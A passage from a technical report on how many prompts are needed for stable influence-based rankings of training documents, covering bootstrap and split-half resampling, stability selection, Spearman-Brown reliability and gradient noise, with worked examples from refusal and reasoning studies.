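The ridge regression of Habibi and colleagues can be bootstrapped without running the model again, even though it has no score matrix to resample. Their formula for a document's score uses the internal features and refusal log-probabilities on each prompt, and the changes in both after a training step on the document. These values can be stored in tables with one row per prompt. For 200 documents, 5,000 prompts and 75 features, the changes take up about 300 MB. Each bootstrap sample draws rows from the tables and repeats the fit.

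### Four documents and six prompts

A small invented matrix shows how a single prompt can determine a ranking.

| Document | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Prompt 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.33 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.17 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.83 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

A ranks first overall. In a bootstrap sample that includes prompt 1 exactly once, A's scores sum to 14 and B's to 13, so A still leads, and further copies of prompt 1 widen the gap. In a sample without prompt 1, A's scores sum to 6 and B's to 12. C is also ahead of A in almost all of these samples, which puts A third. The chance that six draws miss prompt 1 is $(5/6)^6=0.335$, so A comes first in about 66.5% of bootstrap samples. With many prompts, the chance of missing any given one approaches 37%, so a document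 whose rank depends on one prompt will lose that rank in more than a third of samples.

The set can be split into prompts 1 to 3 and prompts 4 to 6. In the first half, the sums for A, B, C and D are 11, 7, 6 and 1, and A ranks first. In the second half, they are 3, 6, 5 and 2, and A ranks third. Spearman's correlation between the halves is 0.4. In all ten possible splits, A leads the half that contains prompt 1 and trails B and C in the other.

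In practice, some columns of a score matrix can have scores of much larger magnitude than others, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) recommends examining this imbalance before choosing an attribution method. A dominant prompt can still be worth keeping. If prompt 1 poses a rare situation in which document A matters, its score of 9 is useful evidence. The bootstrap shows only that the evidence for A's first place comes from one prompt, and the natural response is to write more prompts like it.

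### Drawing whole scenarios

Both procedures assume that the columns are independent draws, but often they are not. A set of 200 prompts may consist of 40 scenarios in five wordings each, and a document that scores highly on one wording will tend to score highly on the other four. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out that related questions violate the independence a plain bootstrap requires. A second researcher would come up with new scenarios, not just reword the old ones, so both procedures should draw whole scenarios, each with all its wordings and completions.

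Suppose that each of the six prompts above came in five wordings with identical scores. The 30 columns would contain no more information than the original six. Resampling the six scenarios gives A's average a standard error of 1.22, but resampling the 30 columns singly gives 0.54. When the wordings agree less closely, the error is smaller. The usual formula, which *GYROval* (2026) cites in discussing the evaluation of language models, is the design effect

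$$1+\rho\,(w-1),$$

where $w$ is the number of wordings per scenario and $\rho$ is the correlation between a document's scores on two wordings of the same scenario. With five wordings and $\rho=0.6$ it equals 3.4. The variance of the document's average is then 3.4 times as large as resampling by column would indicate, and the 200 prompts are worth about 59 independent ones.

If every scenario has the same number of wordings, the simplest approach is to average the columns within each scenario and then resample the averages. Resampling wordings within each scenario is unnecessary because differences between the scenario averages already include the variation due to wording. If the number of wordings varies, the researcher must decide whether to give equal weight to each scenario or to each prompt.

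*SWAY* (2026) follows this practice in measuring sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. It asks each question twice, once asserting that the answer is yes and once asserting that it is no, and scores the model by a log ratio of the resulting probabilities. The bootstrap resamples base questions 5,000 times, keeping the two versions of each question together. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, also resamples whole clusters and treats repeated answers to one question as a cluster.

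Another reason to keep a question's completions together arises when their scores are centred within the question, as in the judge-based gradient that Paulo and colleagues used. Suppose four completions score 2, 2, 2 and 8. Their mean is 3.5, so their weights are −1.5, −1.5, −1.5 and 4.5, which add up to zero. If a resample contains the last completion twice and two of the others, the weights add up to 6. Features that the completions share, such as being in English, then no longer cancel, and the resample ranks documents partly by their effect on those features. To study the noise from completions, a researcher should redraw them within each question and then recompute the mean.

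Resampling by scenario does not fix small samples. *GYROval* cites a customary minimum of about 50 clusters for clustered standard errors, and Paulo and colleagues had 44 questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard confidence intervals, including clustered ones, can fail with small datasets.

### How often a document makes the list

A developer who plans to delete $k$ documents needs to know which entries on the top-$k$ list are dependable. A document's inclusion frequency is the share of resampled prompt sets in which it enters that list. The frequencies for the four documents, with ties shared equally, are as follows.

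| Document | Top 1, bootstrap | Top 2, bootstrap | Top 2, half-sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each column adds up to $k$. B has a lower average score than A but is the safer choice for a list of two, because it is on that list in every sample.

The idea comes from stability selection, a method for deciding which of many variables matter in a regression. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) draws random halves of the data without replacement, runs the selection on each half, and keeps the variables selected in a large enough share of the runs. They report that cutoffs for this share between 0.6 and 0.9 give similar results and that 100 subsamples are enough in practice. For attribution, the prompts replace the observations and the documents replace the variables.

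*Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) describes a later version by Shah and Samworth that draws the halves in disjoint pairs. A researcher can therefore use the same splits to measure both split-half agreement, by comparing the two rankings in each pair, and inclusion frequency, by counting how often each document makes the list across all the halves. The frequencies can also be used to predict the overlap between lists from two independent prompt sets. A document that enters the list with probability $\pi_i$ is in both lists with probability $\pi_i^2$, so the expected overlap at $k$ is $\frac{1}{k}\sum_i\pi_i^2$. If 40 documents always make a list of 100 and another 120 each make it half the time, two such lists will share 70 documents on average.

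Meinshausen and Bühlmann also prove a bound on false selections. If each run selects $q$ of $N$ variables and the cutoff is $\pi$, the expected number of irrelevant variables that pass is at most

$$\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,N}.$$

For lists of 100 from 5,900 documents and a cutoff of 0.9, the bound is 2.1. Like the chance correction for overlap, it requires that all irrelevant documents be equally likely to be selected by chance, which is often untrue of attribution methods. It is also unclear which documents count as irrelevant when nearly all have some small influence. Even without the bound, the frequencies are useful for describing how the list varies.

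Near-duplicates can lower inclusion frequencies and make the list look less stable than it is. If two copies of a text alternate in the last place on the list, each may appear in only half of the samples, although one of them is always there. Bouadi and colleagues note that small changes in estimation can reorder training tasks that are partly interchangeable. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's definition extends to sets of variables, so one can count how often at least one member of a group is selected.

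Brazilek and colleagues in effect report an inclusion frequency, but over training seeds instead of prompts. They ranked 236 documents, half of them sections from the advocates' edits, by influence on the 80 animal-welfare queries. In all five training runs, the top ten consisted entirely of the advocates' edits, but which edits made it varied. A section on one restaurant group's promise to phase out battery-cage eggs made the top ten in four of the five runs, and several others made it in three. With only five runs, four out of five is compatible with a true frequency anywhere from about 0.3 to nearly 1. The evidence is much stronger that the edits are influential as a group than that any particular one belongs in the top ten.

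### Nearly tied documents

Bootstrap frequencies can also overstate the certainty of a ranking. Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, prove that the standard bootstrap does not correctly estimate the distribution of ranks when items are tied or nearly tied. Two items are nearly tied when the true gap between them is no larger than the sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Thousands of documents with similar scores will usually include many such pairs, some with one document on each side of rank $k$.

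The bootstrap starts from the observed gaps, which are partly due to chance. Suppose two documents have exactly equal true influence. Let $Z$ be the observed difference between their averages divided by its standard error, and let $\Phi$ be the standard normal distribution function. One document leads the other in a share of about $\Phi(Z)$ of the bootstrap samples. Because their true influence is equal, $Z$ has a standard normal distribution, so every share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The bootstrap will therefore put one or the other ahead in more than 90% of samples for one prompt set in five.

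Hall and Miller address this by drawing fewer than $n$ observations each time. With $m$ draws, the share becomes about $\Phi(\sqrt{m/n}\,Z)$, which is closer to one half. At $m=n/4$, one of two tied documents leads in more than 90% of resamples for only 1% of prompt sets. Hall and Miller also ranked 75 Australian schools by exam results. The standard bootstrap gave 95% intervals averaging over 14 places wide. Using samples 35.5% of the original size made the intervals 58% wider on average, and the widest covered 81% of the possible ranks.

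They chose 35.5% by matching, across all pairs of schools, the bootstrap probability that one school outranks another to an estimate of the true probability. The theory requires $m$ to be a small fraction of $n$ but still large in absolute terms. With 44 questions, 35.5% would give samples of about 16, which is not large. Smaller samples also make real differences harder to detect. In the four-document example, drawing only three prompts lowers A's share of first places from 66.5% to 42%. When the ranked items far outnumber the observations, Hall and Miller suggest treating $m$ as a sensitivity setting and computing results for several values.

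They also warn that using the same draw for every document, which they call the synchronous bootstrap, can produce intervals that are too narrow. In a dataset of 30 observations on 6,319 genes, similar in shape to 44 questions and 5,900 documents, drawing separately for each gene gave wider intervals. That analysis also suggested that the top gene would probably fall outside the top twenty if the experiment were repeated.

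However, separate draws seem a poor choice for attribution. The case for them is that the errors of the top items are nearly independent, but all influence scores in a column contain the same prompt gradient. Two copies of a document always receive the same score, yet separate draws would order them at random. It is better to keep the shared draw and treat the resulting intervals as probably too narrow. Split halves are less prone to overstating stability, because two halves of an independent sample have independent errors and chance orders tied documents differently in each half. They are the safer basis for a single figure of agreement, while the bootstrap gives more detail about particular documents.

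### Flaws that all the prompts share

Resampling measures only the variation among the prompts in the set. We can write document $i$'s score on prompt $j$ as $S_{ij}=t_i+b_i+e_{ij}$, where $t_i$ is the document's true influence on the disposition, $b_i$ is an error common to all the prompts, and $e_{ij}$ varies from prompt to prompt. Both procedures change which $e_{ij}$ are included, but $b_i$ is included every time. If all six prompts in the example shared an irrelevant feature that added 10 to each of D's scores, D would rank first in every bootstrap sample and in both halves of every split.

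The form of the answer can be such a feature. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rendered the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false, a choice of four letters, and JSON, and compared the gradients of the resulting examples. After correction for noise, the cosine similarity was about 0.4 between different benchmarks with the same kind of format, and about 0 between different kinds of format for the same benchmark. When LESS selected examples to improve performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, examples with letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool. The target's format was over-represented across three training seeds. If every prompt about harmful advice required a yes or no, the top documents could be those with yes-or-no answers, and the split-half agreement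 would be high partly for that reason.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) drew eight random samples of 500 test prompts and 500 training examples, and a manual review found the same clusters of behaviour each time, including one for formatting. The paper concludes from this qualitative check that the clusters are real features of the model's training, not sampling noise. The repetition is evidence against sampling noise, but all eight samples came from one pool of prompts, so a bias throughout the pool would have appeared in every sample.

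## How many prompts a stable ranking needs

Split-half agreement measures how much a ranking based on half the prompts would change with a different set of the same size. To decide how many prompts to write, a researcher also has to predict the agreement at other sizes. This agreement depends on how much of the variation in the score matrix comes from the documents themselves and how much comes from particular pairings of a document with a prompt.

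### Documents, prompts and their interaction

Write the influence score of document $i$ on prompt $j$ as

$$S_{ij}=\mu+\alpha_i+\beta_j+\gamma_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score over all documents and all prompts that the source could produce. The document effect $\alpha_i$ is document $i$'s average score minus $\mu$. The prompt effect $\beta_j$ is how much prompt $j$ raises or lowers all documents' scores by the same amount. The interaction $\gamma_{ij}$ is the remainder, which is large when, for example, a document about car repairs matters a great deal for one question about brakes and hardly at all for the other prompts.

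Averaging over $n$ prompts gives $\bar S_i=\mu+\alpha_i+\bar\beta+\bar\gamma_i$. The difference between two documents is then

$$\bar S_i-\bar S_l=(\alpha_i-\alpha_l)+(\bar\gamma_i-\bar\gamma_l).$$

The prompt effects have cancelled, so they cannot change the ranking. A prompt that adds 5 to every document's score leaves the order unchanged. It can make some negative scores positive, which matters to a developer who removes every document with a positive score. A prompt that multiplies every score by ten spreads the documents further apart, and this decomposition counts the extra spread as interaction.

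If the prompts are independent draws and the interaction has variance $\sigma_\gamma^2$, its average over $n$ prompts has variance $\sigma_\gamma^2/n$. This average is the only term that makes rankings differ between two prompt sets from the same source.

With sampled completions, $\sigma_\gamma^2$ has two parts: the real interaction, and noise that falls as the number of completions per prompt, $K$, rises. If the real interaction has variance 4 and a single completion adds noise of variance 20, then with 44 prompts and ten completions each, the variance of a document's average is $(4+20/10)/44=0.136$. Spreading the same 440 completions over 110 prompts reduces it to $(4+20/4)/110=0.082$. For a fixed total number of completions, it is therefore better to use more prompts with fewer completions each, although the gain is somewhat smaller than calculated here because a mean score from four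 completions is a noisier baseline than one from ten.

### Reliability and the Spearman-Brown formula

Reliability is the expected correlation between document scores from two independent prompt sets of the same size and source. Both sets contain the same document effects, with variance $\sigma_\alpha^2$, but their interaction noise is independent. The covariance between the two sets of scores is therefore $\sigma_\alpha^2$, and each set has variance $\sigma_\alpha^2+\sigma_\gamma^2/n$. Dividing one by the other gives

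$$R_n=\frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{\sigma_\alpha^2+\sigma_\gamma^2/n}=\frac{n}{n+h},\qquad h=\frac{\sigma_\gamma^2}{\sigma_\alpha^2}.$$

The ratio $h$ is the number of prompts at which reliability reaches 0.5. A target reliability of $R$ requires $n=hR/(1-R)$ prompts, which is $9h$ for 0.90, $19h$ for 0.95 and $99h$ for 0.99.

Knowing the reliability at one size is enough to find $h$, since $h=n(1-R_n)/R_n$. Substituting this into the formula for a set $c$ times as large gives

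$$R_{cn}=\frac{c\,R_n}{1+(c-1)R_n}.$$

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910 to predict how lengthening a psychological test would change its reliability. Here, documents correspond to the test-takers and prompts to the questions.

Suppose a researcher has 40 prompts and finds that scores from random halves of them correlate at 0.60 on average. Each half has 20 prompts, so $h=20\times0.4/0.6=13.3$. The full set has a reliability of $2\times0.6/1.6=0.75$. Reaching 0.90 would take $9\times13.3=120$ prompts, three times as many.

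One can also estimate the two variances directly. In the invented matrix of four documents and six prompts from the previous section, subtracting the row and column effects leaves a sum of squares of 40.8. Dividing by $(4-1)(6-1)=15$ gives $\sigma_\gamma^2=2.72$. The four row averages have a variance of 0.69, of which $2.72/6=0.45$ is noise, so $\sigma_\alpha^2$ is about 0.24. The reliability is only 0.35, and raising it to 0.90 would take about 100 prompts. Four documents are far too few for a serious estimate, but the same calculation works for 5,900 documents.

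The correlation between any particular pair of prompt sets can differ a good deal from $R_n$. Millions of documents do not prevent this, because all their errors come from the same few prompt gradients.

Reliability also doesn't measure errors common to every prompt, since these are part of $\alpha_i$, and it doesn't show that the attribution method is right. Bouadi and colleagues point out that two methods can each be reproducible while disagreeing about which training tasks matter. However, $R_n$ understates how closely a ranking matches the one that an unlimited number of prompts from the same source would give. The correlation between the two is $\sqrt{R_n}$, or 0.87 when the reliability is 0.75.

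### Noise in the averaged query gradient

The quantity $h$ can also be interpreted in terms of gradients. A document's average score is the inner product of its transformed gradient and the average of the prompt gradients $g_j$. The average prompt gradient estimates $m=\mathbb{E}[g_j]$, the mean gradient over all prompts from the source.

Developers face the same estimation problem when they choose how many examples to average in each training step. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, showed that the answer depends on a "gradient noise scale". If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the individual gradients, the squared error of an average of $n$, relative to the squared length of $m$, is

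$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert\bar g-m\rVert^2}{\lVert m\rVert^2}=\frac{1}{n}\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{\lVert m\rVert^2}=\frac{B}{n}.$$

When $n$ equals the simple noise scale $B$, the error is as large as the gradient itself.

For attribution, the errors that matter are those that change document scores. Let $P=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}$ be the matrix in the influence formula, let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the document gradients, and let $A=PCP$. The variance of the document effects is $m^\top Am$ and that of the interaction is $\operatorname{tr}(A\Sigma)$, so

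$$h=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(A\Sigma)}{m^\top A\,m}.$$

This has the same form as the full noise scale of McCandlish and colleagues, with $A$ in place of the Hessian. If $A$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, $h$ equals $B$.

The practical value of $B$ is that a researcher can estimate it from the prompts alone, before paying for a pass over the training data. McCandlish and colleagues do so by comparing gradient lengths at two batch sizes. Let $a_1$ be the mean squared length of single-prompt gradients and $a_n$ the squared length of their average. Then

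$$\lVert m\rVert^2\approx\frac{n\,a_n-a_1}{n-1},\qquad \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)\approx\frac{n\,(a_1-a_n)}{n-1}.$$

With 40 prompts, $a_1=10$ and $a_{40}=1$, the two estimates are 0.77 and 9.2. The noise scale is then 12, which suggests about 108 prompts for a reliability of 0.90. The estimate of $\lVert m\rVert^2$ is the difference of two noisy quantities, so in a small pilot it can be near zero or negative. If so, the prompts are too few or too varied to show a common direction.

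How well $B$ approximates $h$ for document rankings is an open question. In training, McCandlish and colleagues found that the simple noise scale tracked the batch size beyond which returns diminish, but the ratio of the two varied about tenfold between tasks. It is safer to use $B$ as a first guess and check it against split halves.

### Correlations between single prompts

At $n=1$ the formula becomes $R_1=1/(1+h)$, so the average correlation between the document scores for two single prompts gives a direct estimate of $h$. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) published such correlations in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* for two Cohere language models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million pretraining documents for influence on the models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions, and correlated the scores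 for every pair of questions.

The last two columns below apply the formula to their averages.

| Questions | Model | Mean correlation between single questions | Questions for reliability 0.50 | Questions for reliability 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of a line | 7B | 0.32 | 2 | 19 |
| Linear equations | 35B | 0.16 | 5 | 47 |
| Factual | 7B | 0.06 | 16 | 141 |
| Factual | 35B | 0.03 | 32 | 291 |

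The number of prompts needed for a stable ranking varies by a factor of 15 within one study. Slope questions all call for the same procedure, so largely the same documents help with each of them. A question about the symbol for gold has little in common with one about a Shakespeare play, so an average over such questions takes many prompts to stabilize.

These are not dispositions. The numbers in the last two columns are probably too low, because Ruis and colleagues leave pairs without a significant correlation out of the averages they plot by question type, which raises those averages. The formula also assumes that the scores for different questions have about the same spread.

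Prompts can correlate highly because they have a similar form. Two slope questions that the 35B model answered in identical steps had a correlation of 0.89. Another pair, from the 7B model, had a correlation of 0.55, and its answers used the same steps but one had fewer line breaks. Ruis and colleagues also wrote control questions that look like the mathematical ones but require no reasoning, for example by stating the slope and then asking for it. For the 7B model, one such control had an average correlation of only 0.05 with the real slope questions, but two controls about children on a bus and marbles in a jar had a correlation of 0.38 with each other. Only 34 of the 190 pairs of linear-equation questions had a higher correlation than the highest one between a linear-equation question and a question that required no reasoning. Ruis and colleagues conclude that superficial features explain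 most of the agreement among the linear-equation questions. A set of 47 of these questions might therefore rank documents very reliably by their formatting.

### Why a top-k list takes more prompts

A correlation can be high while documents close to the cutoff keep changing places. Take two documents whose scores differ by $\delta$ on average, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of that difference from prompt to prompt. With $n$ prompts the observed gap has a standard error of $s/\sqrt n$. If it is roughly normally distributed, the chance that the lower document comes out ahead is

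$$\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt n\,\frac{\delta}{s}\right).$$

For a gap of $0.1s$, the error rate is 16% with 100 prompts and 2% with 400. Halving the gap to $0.05s$ quadruples the number of prompts needed for the same error rates, to 400 and 1,600.

Documents near the cutoff can have extremely close scores. Suppose that 5,900 documents have normally distributed scores and that $h=13.3$, as in the earlier example. Neighbours around rank 100 then differ by about 0.004 standard deviations of the document effects, and ordering two of them correctly even 84% of the time would take over a million prompts. In practice, chance decides which of many documents with nearly equal influence fill the last places on the list.

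The expected overlap between two top-100 lists follows from the same assumptions.

| Prompts in each set | Reliability | Expected overlap at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 120 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| 253 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| 1,320 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 2,600 | 0.995 | 0.90 |

Reaching a correlation of 0.90 takes 120 prompts, but reaching an overlap of 0.90 takes 2,600. As the number of prompts $n$ grows, the gap between the correlation and 1 shrinks like $1/n$, while the share of the list that changes shrinks more slowly, like $1/\sqrt n$.

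Real influence scores have a heavier upper tail than the normal distribution. In the study by Ruis and colleagues, the scores of the top 500 documents for a single question followed a power law, falling roughly as rank to the power −0.36. At that rate, the first document scores about five times as high as the hundredth, compared with less than twice as high in the normal example. These wider gaps should make the first few places more stable than the table implies.

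This advantage may be smaller than it looks, because documents with large gradients tend to have both higher scores and larger interaction variances. For one slope question, the top document for the 35B model was a page about lunar eclipses. Ruis and colleagues connect cases like this with earlier reports that influence functions sometimes retrieve unrelated documents with large gradients, and say it is unclear whether such cases are noise.

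### The refusal study

The refusal study by Habibi and colleagues gives the most detailed figures on prompt sets of different sizes for a disposition. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model. The documents were 200 fine-tuning pairs of a request and a reply. Half the replies refuse a harmful request, and half comply with a harmless one. The prompts came from a pool of 11,000, half harmful and half harmless, which they assembled from public safety benchmarks and instruction datasets.

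The influence scores apply to a surrogate for the model's refusals, the ridge regression on 75 internal features described in the first section. Habibi and colleagues fitted it separately to each prompt set and tested how well it predicted whether the model would refuse.

| Prompt set | Prompts | Make-up | Accuracy of the surrogate | Accuracy of always guessing the commoner outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
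| Harmful, natural | 5,326 | All harmful, refusals more common | 67.3% | 62.6% |
| Harmful, balanced | 3,986 | All harmful, half refused | 63.9% | 50.0% |
| Mixed | 5,000 | Half harmful, half harmless | 69.6% | 68.0% |

On the three random sets of 2,000 harmful prompts that the previous section mentioned, the surrogate's accuracy was 63% to 67%.

Document scores from the two large harmful-only prompt sets in the previous section had a Spearman correlation of 0.862. Their top-50 lists shared 40 pairs, a Jaccard index of 0.667. Random lists would share 12.5 on average, so the chance-corrected overlap is 0.73. The overlap adds little information beyond the correlation, because normally distributed scores that correlate this strongly would share about 37 of their top 50. Neither the correlation nor the overlap measures reliability, because the two sets share most of their prompts.

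Agreement fell when harmless prompts were included. Scores from the mixed set correlated with those from the harmful-only sets at 0.627 to 0.721, even though the mixed set's harmful half came from the same pool. The mixed set also separated refusal examples from compliance examples far better: their average influence differed by 0.72 standard deviations, compared with 0.08 to 0.25 on the harmful-only sets. A larger sample of harmful prompts probably would not produce this change, because the mixed set measures whether the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, while the harmful-only sets measure which harmful requests it refuses.

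In the three small sets, this gap ranged from −1.04 to 0.20, so even its sign varied between draws. The other figures for these sets describe the surrogate's 75 feature weights, not the 200 documents. Pairs of sets shared two to four of the five features with the largest weights (Jaccard indices of 0.25 to 0.67) and 11 to 14 of the top 20 (0.38 to 0.54). The overall direction of the weights was steadier, with cosine similarities of 0.79 to 0.81.

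Habibi and colleagues conclude that influence rankings are robust with more than 3,000 prompts but degrade substantially at 2,000. The feature weights suggest a different reading. Two random sets of 2,000 drawn from 5,500 harmful prompts have about 36% of their prompts in common. If the weights are a fixed signal plus noise that averages out over prompts, two sets that share a fraction $f$ of their prompts should have a cosine similarity of about $R+f(1-R)$, where $R$ is the similarity between independent sets. The observed similarity of 0.80 then implies $R\approx0.69$ for sets of 2,000, and an $h$ of about 900.

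With the same $h$, the predicted similarity between a set of 5,326 prompts and a random subset of 3,986 of them is 0.98. The reported similarity between the two large sets was 0.958. Two independent sets of 5,326 prompts would reach only about 0.85. This rough calculation suggests that stability does not change abruptly between 2,000 and 3,000 prompts, and that the large sets agree so closely mainly because they share prompts.

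An $h$ of 900 is also far above the values in the earlier examples. The likely reasons are that the surrogate estimates 75 coefficients at once instead of averaging a single gradient, and that its features predict refusal poorly. Estimation noise enters each document score twice, because the score is the inner product of the estimated weights with an estimated change in them.

A training pair that affects refusal in ways the 75 features do not capture receives no credit. When Habibi and colleagues retrained the model without 86 pairs whose scores marked them as counterproductive, its accuracy on 200 judged replies went from 79.5% to 80.0%, a difference of one reply. Removing 34 pairs that people had chosen after inspecting the affected features raised accuracy to 84.0%, although the comparison had no control with random pairs removed. More prompts would make the scores more repeatable but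 would not by themselves correct the surrogate.

### Plotting agreement against the number of prompts

An agreement curve shows whether the $n/(n+h)$ formula fits a given score matrix. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) plotted agreement against the number of trained models. They fine-tuned 1,000 copies of a language model, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records, and estimated a record's influence by comparing the copies trained with it to those trained without it. They then divided the copies into disjoint groups of $M$, ranked the records by influence using each group, and averaged Spearman's correlation between the groups' rankings. The average rose quickly towards 1 as $M$ grew.

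Their curve covers only self-influence, which is how much training on a record changes the model's prediction of that record. These effects are usually much larger than the effects of other records, so their order probably stabilizes sooner than a ranking of documents by their effect on a disposition would.

The method carries over to prompts directly:

1. Choose several sizes, such as 5, 10, 20 and 40, up to half the number of prompts.
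2. For each size $n$, shuffle the prompts and cut them into disjoint groups of $n$.
3. Average each document's scores within each group, and correlate the results between groups.
4. Repeat with new shuffles, and plot the average correlation and its spread against $n$.
5. Draw $n/(n+h)$ through the points.

Since $1/R_n=1+h/n$, plotting $1/R_n$ against $1/n$ should give a straight line that meets the vertical axis at 1. If the line meets it above 1, some source of disagreement does not shrink as the number of prompts grows. This would happen, for example, if each group of prompts had its own retrained model.

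The groups of prompts have to be disjoint. Many published curves instead show the correlation between random subsets and the full set, which must reach 1 when the subset includes every prompt. When scores are simply averaged over prompts, the results from a random subset of $m$ prompts correlate with those from the full set of $n$ at about $\sqrt{R_m/R_n}$, which is $\sqrt{m/n}$ when the scores are all noise.

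*WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark that ranks six video generators on 50 prompts, includes a curve of this kind. Rankings from subsets of 40 prompts had an average Spearman correlation of 0.972 with the full ranking, but scores of pure noise would still give around 0.89, because each subset contains four fifths of the full set. Only 54.4% of the subsets put all six models in the same order as the full set. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) does the same with subsets of its 60 test cases and 30 simulated raters, and recommends such curves for choosing a sample size. It cautions that they show stability within one pool, not convergence to the wider range of cases that could be generated.

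The average curve can also hide how bad an unlucky prompt set would be. In research on search engines, *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020) plots three curves against the number of test topics, for the best, average and worst subset of each size. For document rankings, it would help to show something similar, such as the lowest 5% of correlations at each $n$, because a developer will act on the ranking from one prompt set, not the average of many.

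### A pilot for choosing the number

The number of prompts needed depends on what is being measured and how the ranking will be used. Nineteen slope questions might be enough for a reliability of 0.90, but factual questions could take hundreds, and the refusal surrogate would take thousands. Paulo and colleagues found that filtering worked about as well with half of their 44 questions as with all of them, though a set of that size may be too small to produce a stable list of individual documents.

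The random seed used in training limits how much adding prompts can improve agreement between repetitions of the study. Suppose that document scores from two seeds correlate at 0.80 on the same prompts, about the middle of the range that Paulo and colleagues report. The seed then adds a variance of $0.25\,\sigma_\alpha^2$ that adding prompts does not reduce. With $h=13.3$, two repetitions, each with new prompts and a newly trained model, would correlate at 0.73 with 120 prompts each and at 0.79 with 1,000. Keeping the 120 prompts but averaging scores over three trained models in each repetition would raise the correlation to 0.84.

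Processing prompts takes little compute compared with processing documents. Ruis and colleagues estimate that scoring a pretraining corpus for a single question takes about as much compute as pretraining itself, and they could hold only about 80 separate question gradients in memory. An averaged gradient takes no more memory than a single one. Once a pilot has measured the noise using a separate column of scores for each prompt, the final run can average over many more prompts with little extra compute, or store them in blocks.

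A pilot could proceed as follows:

1. Decide what the ranking is for, and set a target for that use, such as a reliability of 0.90 or an overlap of 0.70 at the intended list length.
2. Write about 40 scenarios in the same way as the final set, with one wording each, since further wordings of a scenario usually add less information than new scenarios.
3. Compute one gradient per prompt and estimate the noise scale $B$. If the estimate of $\lVert m\rVert^2$ is close to zero, write more prompts before scoring any documents.
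4. Count the prompts whose completions all received the same score. These do not affect the ranking, so if half of the prompts drop out in this way, 120 useful prompts will require about 240 written ones.
5. Score a random sample of a few thousand documents on each prompt separately. This is enough to estimate $h$, which is a ratio of averages over documents, but not to measure the overlap of top-k lists from a large corpus.
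6. Average the correlation between halves over at least 100 random splits, calculate $h$, and draw the agreement curve.
7. Calculate $n=hR/(1-R)$ for a range of plausible values of $h$. In the example with 40 prompts, a correlation between halves of 0.60 led to 120 prompts. If the true value were 0.50 the answer would be 180, and if it were 0.70 it would be 77. Planning for the upper end is sensible when prompts are cheap.
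8. Collect the remaining prompts from the same source, rank all the documents, and repeat the split-half test on the final set, this time with the overlap at $k$ included. If the result falls short of the target, add prompts or use a coarser ranking, for instance by website instead of by document.

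## Rewording the prompts

The pilot in the previous section uses one wording per scenario. If another researcher worded the same scenarios differently, the ranking of training documents might change. No published study appears to have tested this directly for a disposition by rewording a set of prompts, keeping the scenarios the same, and ranking the documents again. Habibi et al. and Paulo et al. changed which prompts they used but did not reword them. Evidence about the size of the effect comes from derivation and from experiments on related problems.

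### What a paraphrase changes

Rewording a prompt can change the model's answer. It can also change the score of an unchanged answer, because the judge usually reads the question too, as it does in the work of Paulo and colleagues. They tested one change of wording in the judge's instructions, and removing the sentence "I am worried it might be harmful for humans" made no substantial difference to the scores.

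Even if the answer and its score stay the same, the gradient changes. The log-probability of a completion $y$ with $T$ tokens is

$$\log p_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

and the prompt $x$ appears in every term. In each linear layer, the gradient is a sum over token positions, a decomposition that Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, use to locate influence within a document. The sum includes the positions of the prompt itself, because the completion's tokens attend to them. New words in the prompt therefore replace some terms of the sum and alter the rest through the context.

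A paraphrase can also change the length of the gradient. If the model assigns probability $p$ to an answer token, the gradient of the token's log-probability is $(1-p)$ times the gradient of its log-odds. If a rewording raises $p$ from 0.90 to 0.99 without changing the log-odds gradient, the log-probability gradient shrinks to a tenth of its length. The ranking for that prompt stays the same, but the prompt counts for a tenth as much in the average over all prompts.

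Two wordings with similar gradients can still produce different scores, because the matrix $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}$ stretches gradients along directions in which the training loss is flat. For example, if two wordings have gradients (1, 0.05) and (1, −0.05), their cosine similarity is 0.995. If the matrix multiplies the second coordinate by 100, the gradients become (1, 5) and (1, −5), and their cosine similarity falls to −0.92. Documents that differ mainly in the second coordinate would swap places in the ranking. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) describes the same sensitivity to small changes in the training data and derives bounds on how much influence can change, but it does not vary the wording of the query.

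### Keeping the completion or sampling it again

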